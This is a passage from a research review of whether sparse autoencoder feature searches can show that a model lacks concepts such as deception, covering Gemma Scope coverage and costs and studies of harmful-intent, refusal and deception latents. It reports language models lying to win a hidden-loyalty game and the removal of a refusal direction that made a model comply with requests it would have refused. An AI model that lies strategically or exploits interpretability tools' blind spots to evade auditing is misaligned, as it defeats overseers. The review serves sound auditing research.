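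This seems to conflict with an earlier test by Bussmann and colleagues, in which reducing the weights of inner levels made absorption worse. But a mild reduction may help even if a drastic one does not, and they made each level's weight proportional to the number of latents it added. If they used their usual five levels, the smallest level had only about a seventeenth of the weight of the largest.

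Choosing among similar Matryoshka designs will be difficult. Chanin trained four slightly different ones with three seeds each and scored them on standard tests. Only seven of the 34 measures clearly distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design scored best with each seed.

### Which latents come back

Nesting also doesn't make a dictionary reproducible. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, caution that it does not guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels. They tried to build a stable core of latents by repeating a cycle:

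1. Train a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B.
2. Score the latents in its smallest level by how much they affect the model's next-token predictions.
3. Keep the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Start a new SAE with that group's encoder directions frozen, and reset everything else.

The procedure ran for seven cycles and selected 197 of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 latents in both of the last two. More than 197 latents could be reproducible, since the procedure considered only the smallest level and kept only the latents with the largest effects. Independent runs might not rediscover those 197, because each cycle inherited the previous cycle's directions.

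The scoring also makes the core a poor place to look for rare concepts. Martin-Linares and Ling score a latent by a high percentile of its effect over sampled tokens, and give the 99th as an example. At that setting, a latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens would score zero, however important it was when active. An auditor could use a core built this way as a stable set of common concepts for testing her search, but the lack of a deception latent in the core would be almost no evidence that the network has no deception feature.

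### Dictionaries with explicit trees

A Matryoshka SAE orders latents from general to specific, but it doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one. An auditor who finds a latent for dishonesty might want to see the more specific latents under it, in case one represents the narrower behaviour she is looking for. The usual way to find them is to look for latents that activate only when the general one does.

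*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can produce nonsense. In one of the paper's dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, a latent for times of day and days of the week appeared to be the parent of one that activated on "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the time latent was also weakly active. Another latent, which had no clear meaning and was active on about 20% of tokens, appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

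Their alternative, the Tree SAE, assigns each specific latent to a parent during training and lets it activate only when the parent is active. It also trains each layer of the tree to improve on the reconstruction from the layers above, so parent and child must both contribute to the reconstruction. To check the pairs, Cao and colleagues trained a probe for each child concept and tested whether both latents were among the five whose directions best matched the probe. Tree SAEs produced substantially more pairs that passed than Matryoshka SAEs did. With about 24,000 latents, the two designs did about equally well on absorption, and the Tree SAE reconstructed the activations better.

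The tree might help an auditor follow a general concept down to its special cases, but it could also cause her to miss features in a new way. If the parent latent fails to activate on an unusual example of deception, none of its children can activate, even if one of them fits the example exactly. Tree SAEs also had more dead latents than the other designs, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure, so she has fewer usable latents to search than the nominal width.

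## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2: what a full width search covers and costs

Most auditors will search dictionaries that someone else has trained, because training a new set for a large model is expensive. Google DeepMind has published two large collections. Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different L0 values. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the Gemma 3 models, and its SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs.

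Both collections let an auditor search several widths without training new dictionaries, but they cover the full range of widths at only a few places in each model.

### Which widths exist where

Google trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention component, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both components add their results. Each SAE covers one location, meaning one site in one layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and therefore 78 locations, and Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and 126 locations.

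| Model | Location | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream, layer 12 | 16k, 33k, 65k, 131k, 262k, 524k, 1M |
| | Residual stream, layers 5 and 19 | 16k, 65k, 1M |
| | All others | 16k, 65k |
| Gemma 2 9B | Residual stream, layer 20 | 16k, 33k, 65k, 131k, 262k, 524k, 1M |
| | Residual stream, layers 9 and 31 | 16k, 131k, 1M |
| | All others | 16k, 131k |
| Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream, layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131k |
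| | All others | None |
| Gemma 3, each of five sizes | Residual stream, four layers | 16k, 65k, 262k, 1M |
| | Attention and MLP outputs, same four layers | 16k, 65k, 262k |
| | All others | 16k, 262k |

Of the 204 locations in the 2B and 9B models, two have all seven widths, four have three, and 198 have two. An auditor can't compare widths on the 27B model.

Gemma Scope 2 covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in the same way. The four layers with extra widths lie about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. The largest model has 62 layers and 186 locations, three per layer. Four of these locations have four widths, eight have three, and 174 have two. Each width is four times the previous one, whereas widths double at each step in the full Gemma 2 ladders.

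### Gaps an auditor would face

At most locations, the widest dictionary has far fewer than a million latents. Suppose the frequency law from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to Gemma 2 9B and every latent were alive. At layer 20, a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would have about an even chance of getting its own latent in the widest dictionary. At layer 21, where the widest dictionary has 131,072 latents, a concept would have to be eight times as common to have the same chance.

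Even on the full ladders, other things change along with width. Google trained the 16k dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the 1M dictionaries on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. The 1M dictionaries also used a different range of sparsity penalties, so Lieberum and colleagues leave them out of their matched set, which runs from 16k to 524k. If an auditor finds a latent at 1M that she couldn't find at 524k, the cause could be the extra width, the extra data or the different sparsity.

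Chance is another possible explanation, and Gemma Scope can't rule it out because it uses a single seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds, but only for one combination of width and L0 at the four selected layers. An auditor could use them to check how often a latent reappears at that width, but not whether wider dictionaries are more or less repeatable.

Gemma Scope 2 also covers few L0 values, with targets of 10, 50 and 150 at the four selected layers and 10 and 100 at the others. In Gemma 2 2B, detection of known concepts was best at an L0 of about 200. If the same is true of Gemma 3, the highest target in the collection is slightly below the best value.

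An auditor should also count a dictionary's alive latents before relying on its nominal width. Both collections use JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent stays off until its activation passes a learned threshold. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports on other JumpReLU SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of about 20, 62% of the latents were alive in a dictionary of about 4,000, 41% at 16,000 and only 22% at 65,000. The largest dictionary therefore had sixteen times as many latents as the smallest, but less than six times as many alive ones. In a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents, 90% were alive. The share of alive latents in Google's own dictionaries may be higher or lower than in these JumpReLU SAEs.

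Gemma Scope also has a gap in its coverage of chat models, where an auditor would most want to look for deception of users. It covers only one, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with two widths at three layers. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base model preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but reconstructed its activations less faithfully. They speculate that chat training adds some new features that have little effect on the next token. A concealed goal could well be such a feature, since it might matter only occasionally.

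Gemma Scope 2 largely closes this gap by including a chat version of every base-model dictionary. Google made each chat version by training the base dictionary further on conversations.

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card generally recommends the 65k or 262k width with a medium L0, between 30 and 60. This is reasonable advice for finding useful latents quickly, but supporting a claim of absence would also require searching the narrowest and widest dictionaries.

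Newer collections don't necessarily offer more widths. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Alibaba models, but it has only one width for each of the ordinary (dense) models. It has two for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its network on each token. The 32k dictionaries have an L0 of 50 and the 128k ones have an L0 of 100, so width and sparsity change together.

### What Google leaves open

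Both Google papers list missed features as an unsolved problem. SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and nobody has an easy way to measure how much they miss or how much it matters in practice. Lieberum and colleagues released matched sets of SAEs at different widths partly so that other researchers could study how the dictionaries relate to one another.

McDougall and colleagues trained a whole collection of Matryoshka SAEs, but they also ask whether such SAEs help to resolve feature splitting. The first-letter results of Bussmann and colleagues suggest that they do, but that test is narrow, and McDougall and colleagues were probably right to leave the general question open. They also ask whether SAEs can help to verify that a model is planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals.

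Google mainly evaluates these dictionaries by how well they reconstruct activations, how much the reconstructions damage the model's predictions, and how well a person or language model can describe the latents. A dictionary could do well on all three measures and still lack many rare concepts. An auditor who downloads the dictionaries therefore still doesn't know their coverage, which is the share of known features for which her search would find a matching latent.

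### Training and storage

Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22 million gigabytes) and produced hundreds of billions of SAE parameters.

Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) says the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters. These totals include ordinary SAEs as well as transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers.

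To see where the money goes, take the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Its seven widths contain 2,080,768 latents in total. If training cost is proportional to width times the number of training tokens, the cost at one sparsity level divides up as follows:

| Width | Training tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 0.3% |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 1.0% |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | 2.1% |
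| 131,072 | 8 billion | 4.2% |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 8.4% |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 16.8% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 67.2% |

The widest dictionary takes about two thirds of the total training compute, and the three narrowest together take 3.4%. There is little reason to leave out the narrow ones, since that would save almost no compute and they may contain general latents that the wide ones have lost. Adding a dictionary of two million latents, trained on the same 16 billion tokens as the 1M one, would take more compute than the existing seven combined.

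Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds at a width of 131,072. Training that dictionary on 8 billion tokens would therefore take roughly 24 hours, and training all seven dictionaries would take roughly 24 days. Google used newer chips for many of the widest dictionaries, so the real time was probably shorter.

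Storage at a location grows with the longest training run rather than the number of dictionaries, because every dictionary there can train on the same saved activations. For one location in Gemma 2 9B, activations from 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes, so the 16 billion tokens for the widest dictionary would fill about 200. The other six widths need no additional storage, and neither do extra sparsity levels or seeds. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

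Activations are harder to produce for larger models. *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting them from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger open model. The activations for three billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression, which is manageable. But collecting them at 100 tokens a second would have taken about a year of continuous GPU time, so Goodfire had to build a system that could handle tens of thousands of tokens a second.

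### Running labelled inputs

Once the dictionaries exist, the search that needs the least compute is to rank every latent by how well it separates texts with the target concept from texts without it. Even if encoding took as long per token as training, the same eight chips could run a million tokens through all seven dictionaries at layer 20 in about three minutes. The model also has to process the texts, but only once for all the dictionaries.

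Preparing the texts will probably take the most effort, since someone has to write or check good examples of the model deceiving a user. Some of the two million latents will separate the two groups by chance, so the top-ranked ones need further checking.

### Writing text labels

Labelling every latent costs more. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost per million labels at 160 dollars with GPT-4o mini and 3,400 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at July 2024 prices. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives similar figures of about 200 dollars per million with GPT-4o mini and about 3,000 dollars with GPT-4o. At these rates, labelling all seven dictionaries at layer 20 would cost roughly 400 dollars with GPT-4o mini and 6,000 to 7,000 dollars with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

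Checking the labels can cost more than writing them. EleutherAI estimates that testing each label on five passages with GPT-4o mini costs $125 per million latents. Its experiments used 70 passages per latent, which would cost $1,750 per million at the same rate, about eleven times the cost of writing the labels.

An unchecked label is a weak basis for a null result. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, examined the labels that EleutherAI's software had produced for the first 50 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary, and judged 19 of them to be failures:

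- seven were too broad or too narrow;
- seven described the text that activates the latent, although its effect on the model's next word explained it better;
- three were unclear or far too long;
- two were factually wrong.

Labels that overlook a latent's effect could be especially harmful in an audit. Suppose a latent makes the model more likely to falsely reassure a user who asks whether a task is finished. A label based only on the preceding text might be "questions about progress", and a keyword search for "deception" would miss the latent.

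*Not All Features Are Created Equal* gives examples from the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2. One latent activated on the slash in "coffee/tea" but not on other slashes. A standard labelling method labelled it "or", so a search for "coffee" would have missed it. Another latent responded to big O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time grows. The standard method labelled it "O", and the article's own method labelled it "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty". A third latent activated on African history, database documentation, Python code and tourist guides to Venice, and no method found a description that worked much better than chance.

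The article's labelling method used one ninth as many tokens as the standard method and was slightly more accurate on average. Labelling can therefore be made cheaper, but labelling mistakes seem to be a bigger obstacle for an auditor than the price.

She can avoid much of the work by using public tools. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, can search 50 million latents by label or by running a text through a model. But the two basic widths at every location in Gemma 3 27B contain about 52 million latents at a single L0. If Neuronpedia's figure is current, its search can't include all of Gemma Scope 2, and she should check which dictionaries it includes.

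She should also check that the labels exist. Google announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, but Neuronpedia expected to finish uploading data and generating labels only by 26 January 2026, according to its *Gemma Scope 2* page. During those weeks, a keyword search could have found nothing because the relevant latent had no label yet.

### Testing candidates causally

A latent can activate on deceptive text without contributing to deceptive behaviour. To test whether it contributes, an auditor can switch the latent off or strengthen it while the model generates text, and see whether the behaviour changes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* automates a version of this idea by scoring how easy it is to interpret the effects of intervening on a latent.

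These tests cost far more per latent because the model has to run again for each one. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools to propose an explanation, write examples to test it, and strengthen or weaken the latent. This cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, roughly 2,000 to 8,000 times as much as a cheap label. Testing every latent at layer 20 this way would cost $0.8 million to $3.5 million. The money would mostly go toward testing what activates a latent, since Haiku rarely used the tool for changing the model's output.

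The extra spending didn't improve the scores. The agent's explanations averaged 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for EleutherAI's software. Human experts scored only 67.6%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne considered the experts' explanations better. They suspect the scoring penalises careful explanations because qualifications are hard for a language model to apply.

A sensible auditor would test only a shortlist. Testing the top 100 candidates from each of the seven widths with the same method would cost about $270 to $1,200. Her null result would then cover only the shortlisted latents. If the right latent ranked 101st because her examples of deception were poor, the causal tests would miss it.

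### From one location to a whole model

All of these figures are for one location, at one sparsity level and with one seed. Suppose an auditor wanted the full ladder at all 126 locations in Gemma 2 9B, with five sparsity levels (about the average in Gemma Scope) and three seeds. She would need 1,890 copies of the ladder. If every location costs about the same as layer 20, the totals are:

| | One ladder | 1,890 ladders |
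|---|---|---|
| Latents | 2.1 million | 3.9 billion |
| Training on eight chips | 24 days | 125 years |
| Stored activations | 200 tebibytes | 25 pebibytes |
| Encoding a million labelled tokens | 3 minutes | 4 days |
| Cheap labels | 400 dollars | 790,000 dollars |
| Agent tests of every latent | 0.8 to 3.5 million dollars | 1.5 to 6.7 billion dollars |

Storage is the only requirement that doesn't grow with the number of sparsity levels and seeds. Training is the main obstacle. Google could spread 125 years of work over thousands of chips, but few outside auditors could. Even with one seed, training a full ladder of widths at every location would take about 16 times the computation Google used to train SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 9B, assuming the same number of sparsity levels throughout.

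Three seeds may also be too few. Reliably catching a latent that appears in only one run in twenty takes 59 seeds, and using that many would multiply every resource estimate in the table except storage by about 20.

Some of this work would be redundant. Lieberum and colleagues note that many of the latents in Gemma Scope probably overlap, and the residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next. An auditor could reasonably begin with a few layers of the residual stream. But she would need evidence that her target, if it exists, would be detectable in those layers, and she can't get it from the existing collections for layers where nobody has trained the wider dictionaries.

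Even a search of the full grid would only cover dictionaries with up to about a million latents. If the frequency law holds for Gemma, a concept that appears once in ten million tokens would be less than 50% likely to have its own latent in any given dictionary.

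## Searches for harmful-intent, refusal and deception features

Published searches for safety-relevant features have covered far fewer dictionaries than Gemma Scope offers. They are still informative when there is independent evidence that the model has the concept, because they then serve as positive controls. For harmful intent, the evidence is a probe that detects it almost perfectly. For refusal, it is a direction in the activations whose removal makes a chat model refuse less often. For deception, the only evidence is that researchers saw the models lie. In all three cases, latents did not adequately capture the concept, at least at first, but the researchers mostly varied things other than dictionary width.

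### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well SAE latents detected harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a request as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to see whether SAEs could compete with simpler methods on a practically useful task.

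They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on prompts from the same sources, as well as 3,850 prompts from different sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals). Both test sets included harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words or repeating it in capitals, which a detector that reacted only to dangerous words would misclassify.

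An ordinary probe on the layer 20 activations scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the probability that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Layer 20 therefore contains information about whether a prompt is harmful, and a single direction is enough to extract it.

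Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. Groups of five or more closed most of the gap, but they transferred less well to the unfamiliar prompts than the probe did. Smith and colleagues had expected the latents to transfer better, because they thought a few latents would capture the concept itself, while a probe with access to every dimension would also pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

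An auditor looking here for a single latent that reliably detects harmful intent would have found none, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model lacks the information.

Some of the information was missing from the dictionary. A probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the SAE's reconstruction did almost as well on familiar prompts as one trained on the original activations, but it scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts. A test on familiar prompts alone would have missed this loss. Since the drop was small, the reconstruction must have kept most of the information the probe needed, spread over several latents, and the rest was in the reconstruction error.

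The training data was an obvious possible reason that the SAEs did worse than the probe. Google had trained its original SAEs for this chat model on ordinary pretraining text formatted to look like user prompts, which included none of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues used conversations to train new SAEs and to fine-tune the original ones. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the probe.

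They then tried two stronger measures. They reset some latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones already represented other concepts, and they added the prompts from the harmful-intent task to the SAE's training data. Neither made a difference they could distinguish from noise. This is discouraging for an auditor who hopes to expose a hidden concept by training a new dictionary on examples of it.

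Latents did help to find a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, which also helped the probe. An auditor who ranks latents on labelled examples could also choose one that responds to an accidental pattern, and she might not notice if the pattern were less obvious than a question mark.

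Smith and colleagues suspect that the weak results have a mixture of causes. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant features, or may have learned them imprecisely. Latents for accidental patterns may be just as easy for a detector to use as latents for the real concept. And even in a perfect dictionary, "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features.

The last explanation matters most for a claim of absence. If Gemma has no single feature for harmful intent, no width will produce a latent for it, and a null result at every width would be correct. A probe would still detect harmful intent, much as Olah's "dog detector" works in a layer that has only features for snouts, fur and eyes.

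The experiment can't show whether a wider dictionary would have helped. Google had published dictionaries of only two widths for this layer of the chat model, and Smith and colleagues mainly compare dictionaries that differ in training data or L0.

A reader who commented on the report also suggested that the model may have its own concept of harmful intent, slightly different from the definition behind the labels. A probe learns the labels' definition because it is trained on them, whereas an SAE is trained without them. The reader proposed testing SAEs on something the model itself does, such as refusing.

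### Refusal

Kissane and his co-authors had already studied refusal, in a much smaller model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), they looked for latents matching the "refusal direction", which they computed by a method from Arditi and colleagues. They took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activations on the last token of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

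$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing the direction from the model's activations made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused, so the direction plays a causal role in refusal. The difference alone would not show this, because it might reflect only the topic of the instructions. The researchers therefore had something close to a known feature to look for.

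The experiment compared two SAEs trained on a middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. They differed only in their training text. One used the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

| Variance explained | SAE trained on the Pile | SAE trained on conversations |
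|---|---|---|
| On Pile text | 81% | 74% |
| On conversations | 75% | 81% |

Each SAE was only about six percentage points better on the kind of text it was trained on. The difference for refusal was much larger. A single latent from the conversation SAE approximated the refusal direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE combined. An auditor choosing between the SAEs by their overall scores would have had little reason to expect so large a difference.

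The latents also differed. In the conversation SAE, the two that contributed most to the refusal direction activated at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. In the Pile SAE, the top contributor activated on formatting tokens, often at the end of a reply, and the second activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

The latent in the Pile SAE closest to the refusal direction responded to mentions of harm, often on words such as "bomb". Removing its direction from the model prevented fewer refusals than removing the direction of the best conversation latent. Removing the conversation latent's direction prevented slightly more refusals than removing the refusal direction itself. A search of the Pile dictionary could therefore find a latent for harm but no clean latent for refusal, and whether that counted as a match would depend on the search criterion.

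Kissane and colleagues attribute the difference to how often harmful instructions appear in the training data. The Pile contains plenty of harmful text but few harmful instructions, so using a latent to represent them would do little to reduce an SAE's training loss. If harmful requests were, hypothetically, a hundred times rarer in general text than in conversations, the frequency law from Claude 3 Sonnet implies that an SAE trained on general text would need about a hundred times as many alive latents as one trained on conversations to have the same chance of including the concept.

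Templeton and colleagues couldn't determine whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAE's training data or in the model's. In this experiment, both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the model's training data can't explain why one did better. Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE on the base version of Qwen, before its chat training, using conversations as the text. It captured the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE they had trained on the chat model with Pile text.

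An SAE trained on about 100 million tokens, all from the users' instructions, still reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than the Pile SAE, which was trained on 400 million.

This is compatible with the harmful-intent result. Smith and colleagues found no clear difference from adding the task's own prompts to the training data, but their SAEs were already being trained on conversations, which had brought a large improvement. Both studies support training an SAE on the kind of text in which the target occurs. Only the harmful-intent study tested whether extra examples of the target help once the training data includes such text.

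Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset, so the random seed may explain part of the gap, although Paulo and Belrose found that seeds matter less for the older SAE design used here. The problem probably also affects models other than Qwen, since Krzyzanowski had earlier found that, in Gemma 2 2B, a Gemma Scope SAE trained on pretraining text spread the refusal direction over many latents.

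They didn't vary dictionary width. They suggest repeating the tests on the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B to see whether width can compensate for unsuitable training data. Until someone does this, an auditor can't assume that searching wider and wider dictionaries trained on general text would eventually find what a narrower dictionary trained on conversations finds.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal and non-compliance have different directions, although pushing the activations along any of them makes the model refuse more. An auditor who compares latents with one refusal direction might reject a latent that represents another kind of refusal. She would accept it if she tested its effect on behaviour instead, but that test wouldn't show which kind of refusal it represents.

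### Deception

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had no known direction for deception to compare latents with, so they used a party game about hidden loyalties in which it was obvious whether a model lied. The model joined in the sixth round, with a transcript of the earlier rounds, and was told that it secretly led the minority side. Other players then demanded to know which side it was on. An honest answer would probably make the model lose.

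All 38 models tested lied at least once. The prompt told them to play ruthlessly, and some played only twice, so this is evidence that models can lie to win a game, but it is weak evidence of how often they would lie unprompted. A clear example of lying is still enough to start a feature search.

The researchers searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation", then checked whether the matching latents activated when Gemma lied. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most examples. Only one candidate, a latent for secrecy, activated reliably.

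They also used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. They hand-picked more than 100 latents, including some with labels about deception, identity and concealment, and turned them up or down while the model played. The model generally kept lying or stopped making sense. But turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked on at least one simple topic.

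Suppressing three latents at once did occasionally prevent lying, though it badly damaged the text. Turning up a latent labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make a model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. At least one latent with a relevant label therefore seems to influence lying, so the overall result is less negative than suggested by the paper's subtitle, "our current safety tools are blind".

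DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that labelled deception latents fail to detect strategic lying. That fits what they saw, but it doesn't show that the dictionaries contain no latent for strategic lying. The labels describe text that activates a latent, and a latent labelled "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories in which someone is betrayed. But a model that falsely claims to be on the majority side writes a sincere-sounding speech about trust and openness. A latent that responds to lying by the speaker might have a label about campaign speeches, and a keyword search for deception would miss it.

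Ranking all the latents by how much their activation differs between lies and honest answers would avoid this problem. It would also show whether the secrecy latent is related to lying. Since the whole game is about secret roles, that latent might be just as active when a player tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs more control conditions.

Each model's search also covered only one dictionary width, although wider Gemma Scope dictionaries were available. The small scale is understandable because the researchers had no funding for computing, but it means they did not test whether width affects the result.

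The concept may also have been absent from the layers the researchers searched. They didn't train a probe to separate lies from honest answers in the game, so nobody knows whether those layers encode the distinction. Gemma might represent the false claim simply as a good move and not as deception, in which case the deception latents would be working correctly by staying inactive.

A second experiment did compare latents without relying on labels. The researchers gave Llama 149 prompts that cast it as a stock trader and tempted it to act on inside information. They compared each latent's average activation when the model made the trade with that when it refused. The trades and refusals separated clearly in plots for both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

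DeLeeuw and colleagues think the latents capture ethical decision-making. This seems doubtful, because the most discriminating latents in the smaller model included ones labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These latents may only track how much of the text is about placing a trade. They might help flag insider trading, but they are poor evidence for a deception feature.

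Comparing latents with a probe on the same examples of deception would give better evidence. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this comparison and that ordinary probes did better there too. This suggests that a model's activations can contain more information about deception than an auditor would recover from the latents.

### Latents and probes on 113 tasks

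Harmful intent and deception are vague concepts, so SAEs might do better on simpler ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two groups of examples and trained a classifier on 16 or 128 of them. They compared this with five standard methods that used the activations directly. To make the comparison realistic, they imagined a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. The SAE classifiers were the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the researcher's options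 slightly lowered her average score on new data.

The SAE classifiers also brought no average benefit when there were few examples, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than an ordinary probe when the new data differed from the training data. In one task, the researchers trained classifiers to detect the phrase "living room" and tested them on text in another language. The eight latents most useful on the original text included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects used in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent improved the score on the new text.

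Other studies found similar results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* finds that probes are better than SAE latents at recognising whether a question can be answered when the questions come from a familiar domain. The latents transferred inconsistently to other domains. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, and four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared dictionary widths, first trying all the Gemma Scope dictionaries for this layer and then using widths of 16k, 131k and 1M for the main tests. Width made relatively little difference to the classifiers, which improved with a higher L0 and more latents.

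This suggests that auditors can't rely on a wider dictionary to capture concepts that a probe detects but latents miss. But the finding is an average over many tasks, and it concerns groups of latents. If a narrow dictionary has one latent for a concept and a wide one splits it into ten, a classifier that uses 16 latents could do equally well with both, whereas a search for a single latent might fail in the wide one. When Leask and colleagues tested single latents, the effect of width depended on the task. Researchers could also easily collect examples for all 113 tasks, so the results provide little evidence about very rare concepts, where width should matter most.

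### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these negative results all come from one kind of task, in which the researcher already knew which concept to detect or control. Simpler methods have an advantage here because they can use the activations directly, while an SAE's reconstruction of the activations usually contains less information and never more.

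They think SAEs are much more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept she needs. For example, she might ask what makes people prefer one chatbot reply to another. She can't train a probe for an unknown answer, but she can check which latents predict the preferences. Movva and colleagues did this with data used to train chat models and found, among other things, that people often preferred toxic replies.

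Peng and colleagues' account of where SAEs have succeeded is reasonable, but it offers little support for a claim of absence. An auditor searching for deception already knows which concept she is looking for, so by their account she is using SAEs for the kind of task where they have done worst. If she has good examples of deception, a probe is likely to detect it better than any latent. If she instead searches for unexpected dangers without naming one in advance, which a probe can't do, a null result would mean only that no latent looked alarming.

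Peng and colleagues also point out that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery, because the researcher can test each hypothesis afterwards. If a latent leads her to suspect that toxic replies win more often, she can label the replies for toxicity and check. Testing catches false discoveries, but she can still miss a concept that has no latent, because no latent would prompt her to test for it.

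Researchers disagree about how much the comparison with probes shows. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who commented on the DeepMind report, argues that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that transfer better than ordinary probes. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the dictionary is complete. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that he would have accepted a small gap, but a large one implies a failure to find the right concepts.

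Marks seems right that we can infer little about completeness from poor transfer. But the best single latents couldn't separate even the training prompts, which is a more direct problem for an auditor. Whatever the reason, those dictionaries had no latent that matched harmful intent as the researchers had defined it.

Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise is the main success to set against these cases. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked auditors to discover it. SAE-based techniques at first seemed to be the best tools, but according to Marks, semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, later proved a good alternative. He takes this mainly as a sign that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than expected.

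The exercise shows that SAEs can help auditors find a hidden objective. It can't show how often a search with SAEs would miss one, because the researchers planted only a single objective for the auditors to find. Semantic search may also depend on the objective leaving traces in the training data.

Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when no set of examples can isolate the process of interest. A model might base its answers on its estimate of what is true or on its estimate of what the user believes. If the user is right in every training example, both processes give the same answers, so a probe trained on those answers could learn to detect either one. SAE latents might separate the two processes, because an SAE is trained without labels.

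Another commenter doubted that this would come up often if researchers put enough effort into collecting data. When it does, an auditor has good reason to search the latents, but she has no labelled examples to rank them with and no probe to check whether the information is there.

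## Board games and synthetic data: coverage measured against known features

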